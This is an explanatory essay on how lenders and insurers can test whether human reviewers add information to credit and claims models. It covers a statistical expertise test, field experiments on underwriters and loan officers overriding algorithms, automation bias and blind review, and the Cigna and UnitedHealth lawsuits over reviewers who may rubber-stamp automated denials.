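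Suppose the model values a home at $300,000 and an appraiser values it at $270,000. A $240,000 loan is 80% of the first value but 89% of the second, so a lender with an 80% limit should not have made it. A $150,000 loan on the same home would be 50% or 56%, so the decision would be the same with either value. The appraiser shouldn't see the model's estimate before giving a value, because it could influence the appraisal, and the test would then not properly measure the model's accuracy.

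## Testing what human reviewers know that the model does not

An appraiser who values a home without seeing the model's estimate gives the lender a second opinion, but no reason to prefer it to the estimate. The appraiser may have noticed a damp basement that is missing from the model's data, or may just have guessed differently. Whenever a reviewer disagrees with the primary model, lenders likewise want to know whether the reviewer has information that the model's inputs don't include.

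A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still add useful information, as a less accurate second model can, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show whether the reviewer knows something the model lacks. For example, a reviewer might learn from phone calls which applicants are about to lose their jobs, but be less accurate overall because they also refuse everyone who rents.

### The expertise test

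Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, proposed a test for private information that doesn't depend on who is more accurate. Let X be the model's inputs, Y the outcome and Ŷ the reviewer's judgment. The null hypothesis is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Under the null hypothesis, the reviewer's judgment is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same inputs. A reviewer who uses only the inputs will satisfy this hypothesis however skillfully she uses them, because any rule gives the same answer for the same inputs, apart from random variation. Her judgments can follow the outcomes within such a group only if she is responding to something other than the inputs.

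The test has four steps.

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the reviewer's wrong predictions in all the pairs. (Another measure of loss would also work.)
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the reviewer's two judgments. Then count the wrong predictions again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say 1,000, and find the share of these shuffled datasets that have fewer wrong predictions than the real one. Break ties at random.

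If the null hypothesis is true, a swap is as likely to help as to hurt, so the real count should be somewhere in the middle of the shuffled counts. If almost no shuffled dataset does as well as the real one, the reviewer probably has private information. The p-value is the share from step 4, plus a small correction for the limited number of shuffles.

Suppose a lender's model approves 400 car loans. Before the lender issues them, a reviewer writes down whether she would have approved or refused each one. The lender makes all the loans anyway, so it later sees every outcome, and 90 borrowers default. It then sorts the borrowers into 200 pairs with identical model inputs.

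| Type of pair | Pairs | Effect of a swap on wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| She gave both borrowers the same verdict | 140 | None |
| She gave different verdicts, but both repaid or both defaulted | 40 | None |
| One defaulted, and she would have refused that one | 15 | Two more |
| One defaulted, and she would have refused the other | 5 | Two fewer |

Only the last 20 pairs affect the result. If the reviewer knew nothing beyond the inputs, she would have a 50% chance of getting each of these pairs right, and she would rarely get 15 of them right. Of 1,000 shuffled datasets, about six should have fewer wrong predictions than the real one and about 15 should have the same number. The p-value is about 1.4%, so the lender can reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level.

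The reviewer may still be a worse predictor than the model. Suppose she would have refused 100 of the 400 borrowers and approved the other 300, and that 69 of the 100 repaid and 59 of the 300 defaulted. She would have made 128 wrong predictions, compared with 90 for the model, which approved everyone. Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that she has private information, but not that she should replace the model.

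Her verdicts could nevertheless be worth money. Of the 100 borrowers she would have refused, 31% defaulted, compared with 20% of the others. If the lender earns $2,000 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default, it breaks even at a default rate of 25%, and refusing those 100 people would have saved it $48,000. Counting wrong predictions hides this saving because a lost customer and a default each count as one error.

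Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern among 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals commonly assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. Physicians admitted 86% of the patients, and 55% of their decisions were right, judged by whether the patient needed urgent treatment, died or had to come back within 30 days. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients. It would have admitted 98% of those who needed care, compared with 99% for the physicians.

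The physicians still knew something that the score leaves out. A physician can ask, for example, whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score. In 500 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two decisions would have added wrong predictions in 21 pairs and removed them in two, a result that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 tries. With only 100 pairs, the split was five to one and the p-value was 6.1%, so a failure to reject the null hypothesis may just mean that there were too few cases.

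### Using the test on loans

The test needs an outcome for both people in each pair. If the reviewer's refusals take effect, the lender can't observe whether the people she refused would have repaid. This is why the lender in the example recorded her verdicts without acting on them.

Identical pairs are also hard to find when a model has hundreds of inputs. Suppose the lender pairs someone earning $3,000 a month with someone earning $3,400. A reviewer who prefers the higher income will be right more often than not, and the test result may be mistaken for evidence that she has private information when she has only read the form. For such data, Alur and colleagues suggest testing the reviewer's judgment like any other input, by comparing how well models trained with and without it predict new cases.

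A lender could instead pair people with the same model *score*, which is much easier but changes what the result means. Two people can both score 8% for different reasons, one because of a short credit history and the other because of high debts. A reviewer who weighs those facts better than the model would pass this test without any private information, but she would fail the version that matches all the inputs. Running both versions can help the lender decide whether to collect new data or repair the model.

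The test also assumes that the reviewer's decisions don't change the outcome. Suppose a reviewer requires a guarantor from every third applicant, and having a guarantor makes borrowers less likely to default. Her decisions will then be related to the outcomes even though she used no knowledge of the applicants. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, applied the test to college advisers, whose work consists of actions that can change outcomes. They proved that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for showing that someone aims their actions well, and that no analysis of observational data alone can show this. To show it, a lender would have to randomize some of the actions, for instance by requiring guarantors from a random half of the applicants for whom the reviewer wanted one.

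### Underwriters and an algorithm in auto lending

The main lending studies use other designs. In one of the clearest, a large US auto lender randomly assigned each application to a human underwriter or to an algorithm that decided alone. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports that the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults.

These are relative differences. In an earlier version of the study, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) reported a profitability of 26.4% for the human-underwritten loans. The algorithm's loans were 2.7 percentage points more profitable, and their default rate was 1.6 points lower. The experiment began in 2013 and covered about 2 million applications, about 140,000 of which became loans.

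Many of those loans were still running, so Jansen and colleagues used a model to predict how they would end. These predictions don't seem to explain the profit gap, because the gap was 2.8 points among the roughly 82,000 loans that had already ended.

The underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters did much worse, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable. *Rise of the Machines* treats this as evidence of people's limited capacity for complex analysis, although people often expect human judgment to be most useful for difficult applicants.

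Another possible explanation is how the underwriters were paid. According to Indarte (2021), a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, the lender bid against competitors for loans that car dealers had arranged, and it paid its underwriters an average of $41 per contract plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed. The lender required a higher interest rate from high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, which made its bid less attractive to the dealer. Human underwriters approved an unusually large number of loans just below that threshold. After 36 months, the default rate on these loans was 8 percentage points higher than on loans the algorithm approved in the same range.

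An underwriter who suspects that a borrower will default but wants the $41 has private information but isn't using it for the lender. The experiment therefore shows what the lender gained by replacing underwriters under that pay scheme, which is more practical to know, but it can't show whether the underwriters knew things the algorithm didn't. It also can't show how well an underwriter and the algorithm would have done together, because each application went to only one of them.

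Indarte raised two other doubts. The researchers had no data on rejected applicants, so they couldn't fully check that the two groups of applicants were alike to begin with. An algorithm might also do worse where *soft information* matters more, as it may in small-business lending. Soft information is what a lender learns about a borrower that is hard to reduce to a number, such as whether a business owner gives a believable account of why sales fell last year.

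### Auto loans in the pandemic

Models learn from past data, which became a poor guide when the coronavirus pandemic began. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compared automated and human underwriting of US auto loans before and after the pandemic began, using public records of loans that lenders had packaged into securities.

Lenders usually automate the easier cases, so a simple comparison of default rates would be unfair to human underwriters. Khoei used sudden jumps in automation at certain credit scores. Nissan's finance company automated many more decisions for borrowers who scored at least 720, and Volkswagen's had similar jumps at 660 and 700. Someone with a score of 721 is very similar to someone with 719, but more likely to get an automated decision. On average, crossing a threshold raised that likelihood by about 8.4 percentage points. Dividing the difference in default rates across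 the threshold by the difference in automation rates estimates automation's effect on defaults.

Before the pandemic, Khoei found no significant gap in defaults between automated and human decisions. This is consistent with the auto-lending experiment, because the thresholds are at fairly high credit scores, where the underwriters had done about as well as the algorithm. After the pandemic began, automated loans did worse. Khoei also compared lenders that automated everything with lenders that used both methods.

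| Time since the loan began | Extra defaults on automated loans near the thresholds, in percentage points | Extra defaults at fully automated lenders, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 24 months | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| 36 months | 14.3 | 2.6 |

The estimates near the thresholds are too large to describe automated loans in general. Only 2.7% of loans in that sample defaulted within 36 months, so automation can hardly have added 14 points to the default rate of automated loans overall. At most, the estimates apply to the roughly one in 12 borrowers whose treatment depended on which side of the threshold they were on. Dividing the difference in default rates by such a small share also magnifies the effect of any other difference between the two sides. The evidence that automated loans did worse is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap.

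The comparison between lenders covers more of the market and gives more plausible numbers, but fully automated lenders may differ from the others in ways the data don't record. The gap was widest among borrowers with low credit scores, whose default rate within 12 months was 2.6 percentage points higher at fully automated lenders. In the earlier experiment, the algorithm had its greatest advantage with these same borrowers.

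After the pandemic began, the underwriters made smaller loans than the automated systems did, for shorter periods and for a smaller share of the car's value. Khoei argues that they did this because they realized government payments and pauses on debt collection had temporarily raised credit scores, and because they expected layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest. This is plausible, but Khoei inferred it from the loan terms and did not observe the underwriters' reasoning.

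Borrowers' recorded characteristics, such as income, did not shift between the two methods, so some of the gap may come from the loans themselves. A borrower who owes $35,000 over six years is more likely to default than the same person owing $28,000 over five, and automated loans also began to carry relatively higher interest rates. The underwriters may have been better at setting loan amounts than at judging who would repay.

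The gap narrowed when Khoei followed the loans made up to three years after the pandemic began, probably because lenders had updated their models with newer data. Lenders that used both methods had moved only about 2.6% of their loans from automated to human underwriting. Khoei attributes this to a shortage of underwriters. They take a long time to train, so a lender that wants them to take over when its model fails must already employ them.

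### Human changes to LendingClub's interest rates

In the auto-loan studies, underwriters mostly worked in place of the algorithm, whereas at LendingClub, people reviewed borrowers whom the algorithm had already priced. Woo and colleagues compared LendingClub borrowers from 2007 to 2020 who had identical recorded credit profiles, with and without human verification. The verified borrowers paid higher interest rates, and the human changes to the rates helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's rate.

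A higher interest rate can also cause a default by making the payments harder to afford. The researchers used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate the two effects, and concluded that the changes mostly reflected risk the reviewers had recognized.

This depends on verification being close to random. Besides its random checks, LendingClub required verification for some borrowers, presumably because something about them looked doubtful. If the researchers couldn't fully separate the two groups, the verified borrowers may have been riskier from the start, for reasons not recorded in their profiles. Some borrowers also dropped out. Harvard D3 cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification did not complete it because they never responded. People who had lied about their jobs may have been especially likely to drop out, which would make the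 remaining verified borrowers look safer. The two biases work in opposite directions, but nobody has shown that they cancel out.

Woo and colleagues believe that the reviewers processed the same information differently from the algorithm. The expertise test makes this doubtful for borrowers whose inputs truly match, because processing identical inputs differently can't tell two such people apart. If the reviewers' changes predicted which of them would default, the reviewers must have learned something more, or the matching must have left out something they could see. LendingClub's staff did collect new facts, for example by contacting employers to confirm that borrowers worked there. Better processing could explain the result only if the people compared had the same algorithmic rate but different profiles.

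### Giving lenders a slider

Randomizing the amount of human discretion avoids some of these problems. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran such an experiment with 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit. The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. In November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of the companies a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit based on what they knew about the customer.

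The lenders with the slider increased their deviations from the recommended limits by 18% more than the control group did. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's.

The improvement came from private companies without social media accounts, about which little public information exists. For companies with public accounts or a social media presence, the slider made no significant difference to payments. This is consistent with lenders supplying facts that the model couldn't find. Payments got worse among customers that several lenders were competing for. But lenders with the slider had a much larger increase in sales orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business.

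*Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, offers salience as a rival explanation. The slider may have reminded lenders that they could deviate from the recommended limits, which they already did by more than 50% on average before the experiment. The discussion also points out that deviations were almost three times as large for newer customers as for established ones, although a lender should have more soft information about companies it has dealt with for years.

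Costello and colleagues reply that lenders carefully investigate new customers, for whom the model has few transactions to learn from. Both explanations could be partly right. Even if the slider was only a reminder, the lenders it prompted made better choices, which suggests they knew something useful. The salience objection is more serious for a lender that wants to copy the experiment, because the effect of a reminder may fade, and two months of data can't show whether it did. A larger credit limit may also have helped some customers pay on time for a while, in which case the lenders improved the outcomes without predicting them.

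### Loan officers who can overrule an AI

A Chinese small-business lender gives its staff much more freedom. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied about 18,500 loans that the lender's officers approved in 2024. A model with more than 20,000 variables recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

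The officers often overrode the model, which had recommended refusing 60.9% of the loans they approved. On average, they lent more than it recommended (about 162,000 yuan instead of 127,000), for longer and at a lower interest rate.

The officers' changes reduced profit by an estimated average of about 0.5% of the loan amount. They increased profit in 52% of cases, and the median effect was almost zero, but a small number of very large losses made the average negative. A manager who looked only at how often officers improved on the model would therefore think they were slightly useful, even though their changes reduced total profit.

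The researchers could measure soft information unusually directly because the officers wrote comments explaining their decisions. For instance, one officer noted that an applicant involved in a lawsuit was the plaintiff. The table shows, as a percentage of the loan amount, how much an officer's effect on profit differed when each condition was present.

| Condition | Difference in the officer's effect on profit |
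|---|---|
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | +0.9 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | +0.6 |
| Comment is long | +0.5 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals | −0.7 |
| Last working hour on a Friday | −0.6 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | −1.1 |
| Officer has little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.7 |
| Borrower also has loans elsewhere | −1.4 |
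| Half hour before dinner | −0.4 |

The officers had a better effect when they used soft information, and a worse one when they were tired, had sales targets to meet or faced a complicated case. The evidence on fatigue is the weakest, because the effects of busy hours and of the time before dinner were no longer significant when the researchers included all the conditions in one regression.

In July 2024, the company changed its incentives to give the default rate of an officer's past loans as much weight as the number of new approvals. Afterwards, several kinds of soft information were associated with larger gains, and a shared hometown no longer had a significant effect. Fatigue seemed to matter more, perhaps because careful decisions are more tiring. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that some apparently bad judgment is a response to how the company pays its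 staff.

The weakest part of *The Value of Man in AI + Man* is its estimate of the profit the model would have made. Nobody observed that profit, so the researchers estimated it by scaling each borrower's actual outcome to the loan amount and interest rate the model recommended. Miao Liu of Boston College, in a discussion of the paper, objects most strongly to the assumption that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the model's. Suppose an officer lends 200,000 yuan when the model recommended 100,000, and the borrower defaults. The calculation counts a default on the smaller loan as well. If the borrower could have repaid 100,000, the officer's decision caused the default, and the study understates the harm.

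The problem is greatest for the 60.9% of loans that the model would have refused. For these, the main calculation compares the officer's loan with a loan on the model's terms that the company would never have made. The real alternative was to refuse the applicant and perhaps lend the money to someone else. The researchers partly addressed this by substituting the average interest rate on recent loans, and the patterns in the table largely held. But if the comparison were with making no loan, every overridden refusal that earned a profit would count in the officers' favor. The −0.5% figure is therefore poor evidence that the company would have earned more by following the model's decisions.

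The patterns are more convincing than the average, because an error in the constructed profit would distort them only if it varied with the officers' comments or working hours. The sample leaves out everyone the officers refused, which may still exaggerate the value of soft information. Liu suggests looking separately at loans that both the model and the officer approved. When the researchers did this, long comments and family support were still associated with better results, but the explanations of lawsuits were not.

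### Few, well-aimed overrides

If overruling a model can both help and harm, the lender should care about when officers do it. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions. An officer who overrides 40 decisions and is right 30 times removes 30 errors and adds ten, which leaves 80. If she overrides 200 and is right 90 times, she removes 90 errors but adds 110, and the total rises to 120.

Being right more than half the time is enough only if all errors cost the same. At the 10% break-even default rate used earlier, a reviewer who approves applicants the model refused needs at least nine in ten of them to repay for the lender to break even.

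Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. They varied how much information the evaluators saw and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone. Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the benefit did not rise steadily with disagreement, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The algorithm was already very accurate, and the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections.

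The evaluators were most likely to disagree correctly when the algorithm seemed to contradict itself, as when it might recommend refusing an applicant while listing steady income and a clean repayment record among its main reasons. Showing evaluators the reasons didn't make them disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more accurate. Mainly, they refused fewer people who would have repaid, without a significant increase in approvals of people who would not have (ASU News).

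General differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that a reviewer is useful just because she thinks differently from its model.

A related experiment at a large Asian microloan company suggests that giving reviewers the model's reasons may not be enough. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators did not improve on the algorithm's decisions when they had only a large amount of information or only the algorithm's explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced defaults compared with the algorithm alone. Having both seems to have prompted them to think again and connect facts they had overlooked. A reviewer who gets only a score and a one-line reason may have no way to notice that the reason is wrong.

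### Matching disagreements to their causes

These findings can help a lender work out which of the five causes explains a group of disagreements. In the table, a reviewer "passes" the expertise test if the lender can reject the null hypothesis.

| Possible cause | Finding that fits it | What the lender could look for |
|---|---|---|
| A missing input | Officers did better when they noted family support, and lenders with a slider did better with little-known companies | The reviewer passes when the pairs match on all inputs |
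| A kind of case absent from the training data | Automated auto loans did worse when whole industries shut down at once | The reviewer's advantage is largest for applicants far from the training data |
| A wrongly learned relationship | Evaluators corrected an algorithm that contradicted its own reasons | The reviewer passes when the pairs match on the score, but not when they match on all inputs |
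| A changed relationship | Credit scores became less reliable in the pandemic, and automated lending later recovered | The advantage begins at a certain date and shrinks after retraining |
| Noise | Officers' results varied with the time of day | The reviewer passes neither version, and a second reviewer often disagrees with her |

The evidence for missing inputs is the strongest, since it comes from several kinds of lending and from a randomized experiment. The pandemic fits two rows of the table, and the auto-loan data can't distinguish between them. An underwriter may have distrusted a score of 720 because its meaning had changed, or may have known that the borrower worked for an airline when no model's training data included airlines halting flights. Unfamiliar cases are the hardest to test, because a lender will find few identical pairs among unusual applicants.

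Sales targets don't fit any of the five rows. An underwriter who approves a loan just below the 125% limit to earn a commission may still agree with the algorithm about the risk. The lender should check how it pays its reviewers before it treats their overrides as evidence about the model. Otherwise, it may retrain the model to imitate decisions that reviewers made to win an auction.

When the cause is a missing input, the lender can try to turn the reviewers' comments into data. In the Chinese study, 7.7% of the loans had a comment about family support, which the lender could record as a yes-or-no field. If the field captures what the officers knew, their advantage on those loans should shrink. But a relative's promise is weaker evidence once everyone knows that it raises the chance of approval, and a rushed officer could tick the box without asking. The lender would need evidence for each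 tick, such as a signed guarantee, and would have to keep checking whether those borrowers repaid more often.

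## When reviewers follow the model

A reviewer may know something useful about an applicant but not act on it because she has already seen the model's decision. In the earlier example of the lender with 10,000 applications, the primary model gets 8% of them wrong, and a reviewer who judges every file herself gets 10% wrong, independently of the model. Suppose she starts signing some files without judging them.

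| Files she signs unjudged | Her accuracy | Her disagreements with the model | Model's errors she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 1,640 | 720 |
| Half | 91.0% | 820 | 360 |
| Nine in ten | 91.8% | 164 | 72 |

The reviewer's accuracy rises as she reads fewer files, because the model she copies is slightly more accurate than she is. A manager who ranks reviewers by accuracy would prefer the one who signs nine out of ten files without reading them. The drop in disagreements is not a clear warning either, because reviewers would also disagree less with a better model.

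### How reviewers lose their independence

A reviewer who sees the score before the file may read the file for facts that support the score. She may also count the same fact twice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated a model's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although the two overlapped. Suppose 10% of loan applicants default, and missed payments triple the odds of default. For an applicant with missed payments, the model takes them into account and returns 25%. The reviewer sees the 25%, then notices the missed payments, triples the odds again and arrives at 50%. The refusal now looks much better justified to her, although she has used no information that the model lacked.

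Lack of time makes reviewers more likely to agree with the model because agreeing is usually quicker. Suppose it takes two minutes to confirm a decision and 20 to override one, since an override needs a written reason. A reviewer who must finish 100 files in an eight-hour day can override at most 15, however many of the model's decisions are wrong. Targets can also push reviewers to agree with the model, or to depart from it for bad reasons, as sales targets did for some of the loan officers described earlier.

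Some reviewers aren't allowed to change decisions they disagree with, or can change them in only one direction. If a lender doesn't let its front-desk staff overrule refusals, it will see no overrides of refusals from them, even if they think many of the refusals are wrong.

Fear of blame leads reviewers to avoid the mistakes their employer can see. Suppose the model refuses an applicant, and the reviewer believes the risk of default is only 5%. If she approves the loan, there is a 5% chance that it defaults with her name on it. If she confirms the refusal, nobody will ever find out that it was a mistake. A lender that breaks even at a 10% risk of default would expect to profit from the loan, but a reviewer who cares mostly about her own record will refuse it.

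Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, found several of these pressures in German consumer lending. In 13 interviews about loans of up to roughly €1 million, they spoke with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. They concluded that staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to deviate from the system's recommendation. Bonuses and promotions matter too, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts will probably take fewer risks than one whose bonus depends on loan volume.

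Some interviewees greatly overestimated what the system could do. Advisers called it AI, while managers explained that it applied fixed rules. A reviewer who thinks the system has learned from millions of borrowers has more reason to defer to it than one who knows a manager wrote the rules. Most interviewees still considered human expertise superior, but others thought the automated recommendation was more objective.

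One researcher told Züger and colleagues that at some lenders a loan officer's bad gut feeling is enough to stop a loan, even if everything else looks good. The officer is using discretion, but only to refuse a loan, which carries little risk of blame. Interviews can't show how often any of this happens, and bank employees have a reason to say that people make the decisions.

Banks also use two-person approval, which Germans call the "four-eyes" principle. In the traffic-light system, for example, a risk analyst decides the yellow cases. Züger and colleagues did not measure whether the second person reduces errors, and evidence from other banks is scarce. One clear advantage over a countersignature is that a yellow light gives the analyst no decision to copy. But an analyst who reads the loan officer's recommendation first could follow that instead, and both people may sign more readily because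 they share responsibility.

### Hiding the score

The simplest remedy is blind review, in which the reviewer decides without seeing the model's output. A lender can also have her record and lock a first opinion, then show her the score and let her change her mind. The cheapest option is to leave the score in view throughout.

The next table compares the three for a random 1,000 of the applications, 80 of which the model got wrong. It assumes that a careful reading takes 15 minutes, and that a reviewer who can see the score signs off on half the files without judging them and averages five minutes per file. When she has locked in a first opinion, she spends another ten minutes on each dispute, then keeps 60 of her 72 correct objections and 20 of her 92 mistaken ones. All these figures are invented.

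| | Score in view | Blind | First opinion, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | 83 hours | 250 hours | 277 hours |
| Model's errors caught | 36 | 72 | 60 |
| New errors she would add | 46 | 92 | 20 |
| Errors left if her decision stands | 90 | 100 | 40 |

Blind review finds the most errors, but someone else has to settle the 164 disputes, which takes more time, as it does with a less accurate second model. Recording a first opinion does best here only because I assumed that the reviewer abandons her own mistakes more readily than her correct objections.

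If the reviewer gave way to the model in every dispute, the lender would pay for 277 hours and still have the model's original 80 errors. But it would find out that she had given way, because it would have both of her opinions on record.

A reviewer may defend a locked opinion out of pride, or rush it because she knows she will soon see the score. Hiding the score also withholds help. In the loan experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, seeing the algorithm's reasons made people's overrides more accurate. In everyday work, a lender could therefore show the score after the reviewer records a first opinion, and use fully blind review on a random sample to measure errors.

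Blinding fails if the reviewer can guess the decision from the way the file reached her. If her queue contains only refusals, she knows what the model decided about every applicant in it. The lender has to mix in approved files and remove other clues, such as a priority code or a draft refusal letter.

The lender can also hide the model's score from a reviewer on a random 5% of her files and compare how often she disagrees with the model when the score is hidden and when it is shown. If she disagrees on 16% of the hidden files and 8% of the others, she may be accepting the model's decision on about half of the others without judging them herself. The gap could also mean that seeing the score helps her avoid mistakes, so the lender needs reference decisions for some of the files to distinguish the two explanations.

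### The Joint Research Centre experiment

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight stops a discriminatory model. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played job and loan applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, a task that represented job performance. To represent repayment, they received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender.

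The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favored men and slightly favored Germans.

The researchers then recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the same two countries, and randomly gave 474 of them a fair model, 477 a generic one and 460 no model. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Those with a model saw its grade for every characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told them whether the model took gender and nationality into account, and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

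The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Without a model, they tended to favor women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the discriminatory model. The fair model did not reduce bias based on nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one.

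EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. This is fair, but the summary could wrongly suggest that the professionals obeyed the models. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a model's advice algorithm aversion. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model.

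Overriding decisions regardless of their quality is a different failure from rubber-stamping, and possibly a more expensive one. A useful reviewer follows good advice more often than bad advice. A reviewer who overrides 45% of decisions indiscriminately would look independent to an auditor who checked only her override rate. But in 1,000 loan files with 80 errors, she would correct 36 of those errors and turn 414 sound decisions into new ones.

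The experiment doesn't fully show whether the professionals overlooked the discrimination or accepted it. The generic models were about 92% accurate and the fair ones 85%, so people paid by results had some reason to use the generic ones. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, though only 13 volunteers took part. They also asked for guidance on when to override the model, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

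The setting was also artificial. Participants chose the better of two strangers for a few euros, a decision easier to take lightly than refusing a real loan, and they had no quota or manager. A bank employee with both might follow a model much more often.

### Cigna's PxDx

In health insurance, the person who checks the software may be a doctor who has to sign each denial. The US insurer Cigna reviews claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis codes and other criteria in Cigna's coverage policies. If they don't match, a doctor employed by Cigna as a medical director reviews the proposed denial.

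Patients who sued Cigna in California allege that the doctors signed these denials in batches without evaluating individual claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figure comes from a 2023 investigation by the news organization ProPublica.

Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company says that PxDx speeds up the approval of covered services, and that directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before they approve a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". This matters little for an audit, because a set of fixed rules can also be a primary model.

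Even on Cigna's account, the doctor's check seems weak. Suppose a clinic enters the code for a routine examination when the patient had symptoms that justified the test. The software flags a mismatch, and a doctor who compares the same codes with the same policy will find it too. More time wouldn't help unless the doctor also read the medical record. Cigna says its directors would overturn a denial on appeal if they received information showing the service was necessary. If so, the information most likely to expose an error arrives only after the patient objects.

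A federal judge dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim for benefits in March 2025, along with half of the original plaintiffs. According to Cigna, the judge found nothing in their health plans that prohibited a system like PxDx. The judge let the remaining plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests and violated California's unfair competition law.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court to set deadlines of October 29, 2026 for the plaintiffs' class-action arguments and January 11, 2027 for Cigna's reply. They are sharing evidence with a similar case in Connecticut. When they filed that request, the court had not yet considered whether the case could go ahead as a class action or whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

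### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility by comparing them with similar past patients.

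The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also writes that internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projections, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a coordinator whose patients had projected stays averaging 20 days, 1% would be about five hours.

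UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that only physicians deny coverage, and that they don't rely on the tool to do so. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors.

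The same document says that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews of whether a stay should continue, although they have the final say over the dates. So even if a physician never sees the estimate and judges each file independently, the tool could still help determine which patients have to justify their care, and when. If it projects 17 days, the coordinator may collect the records on day 15 and send a doubtful case to the physician, who might never have received it if the projection had been 30.

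In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims mainly concern whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so a verdict would not establish how many denials were medically wrong.

The evidence may still show a lot about the reviewers. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care, and of how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. It does not have to disclose the source code or the underlying data.

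The court also cited a Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone.

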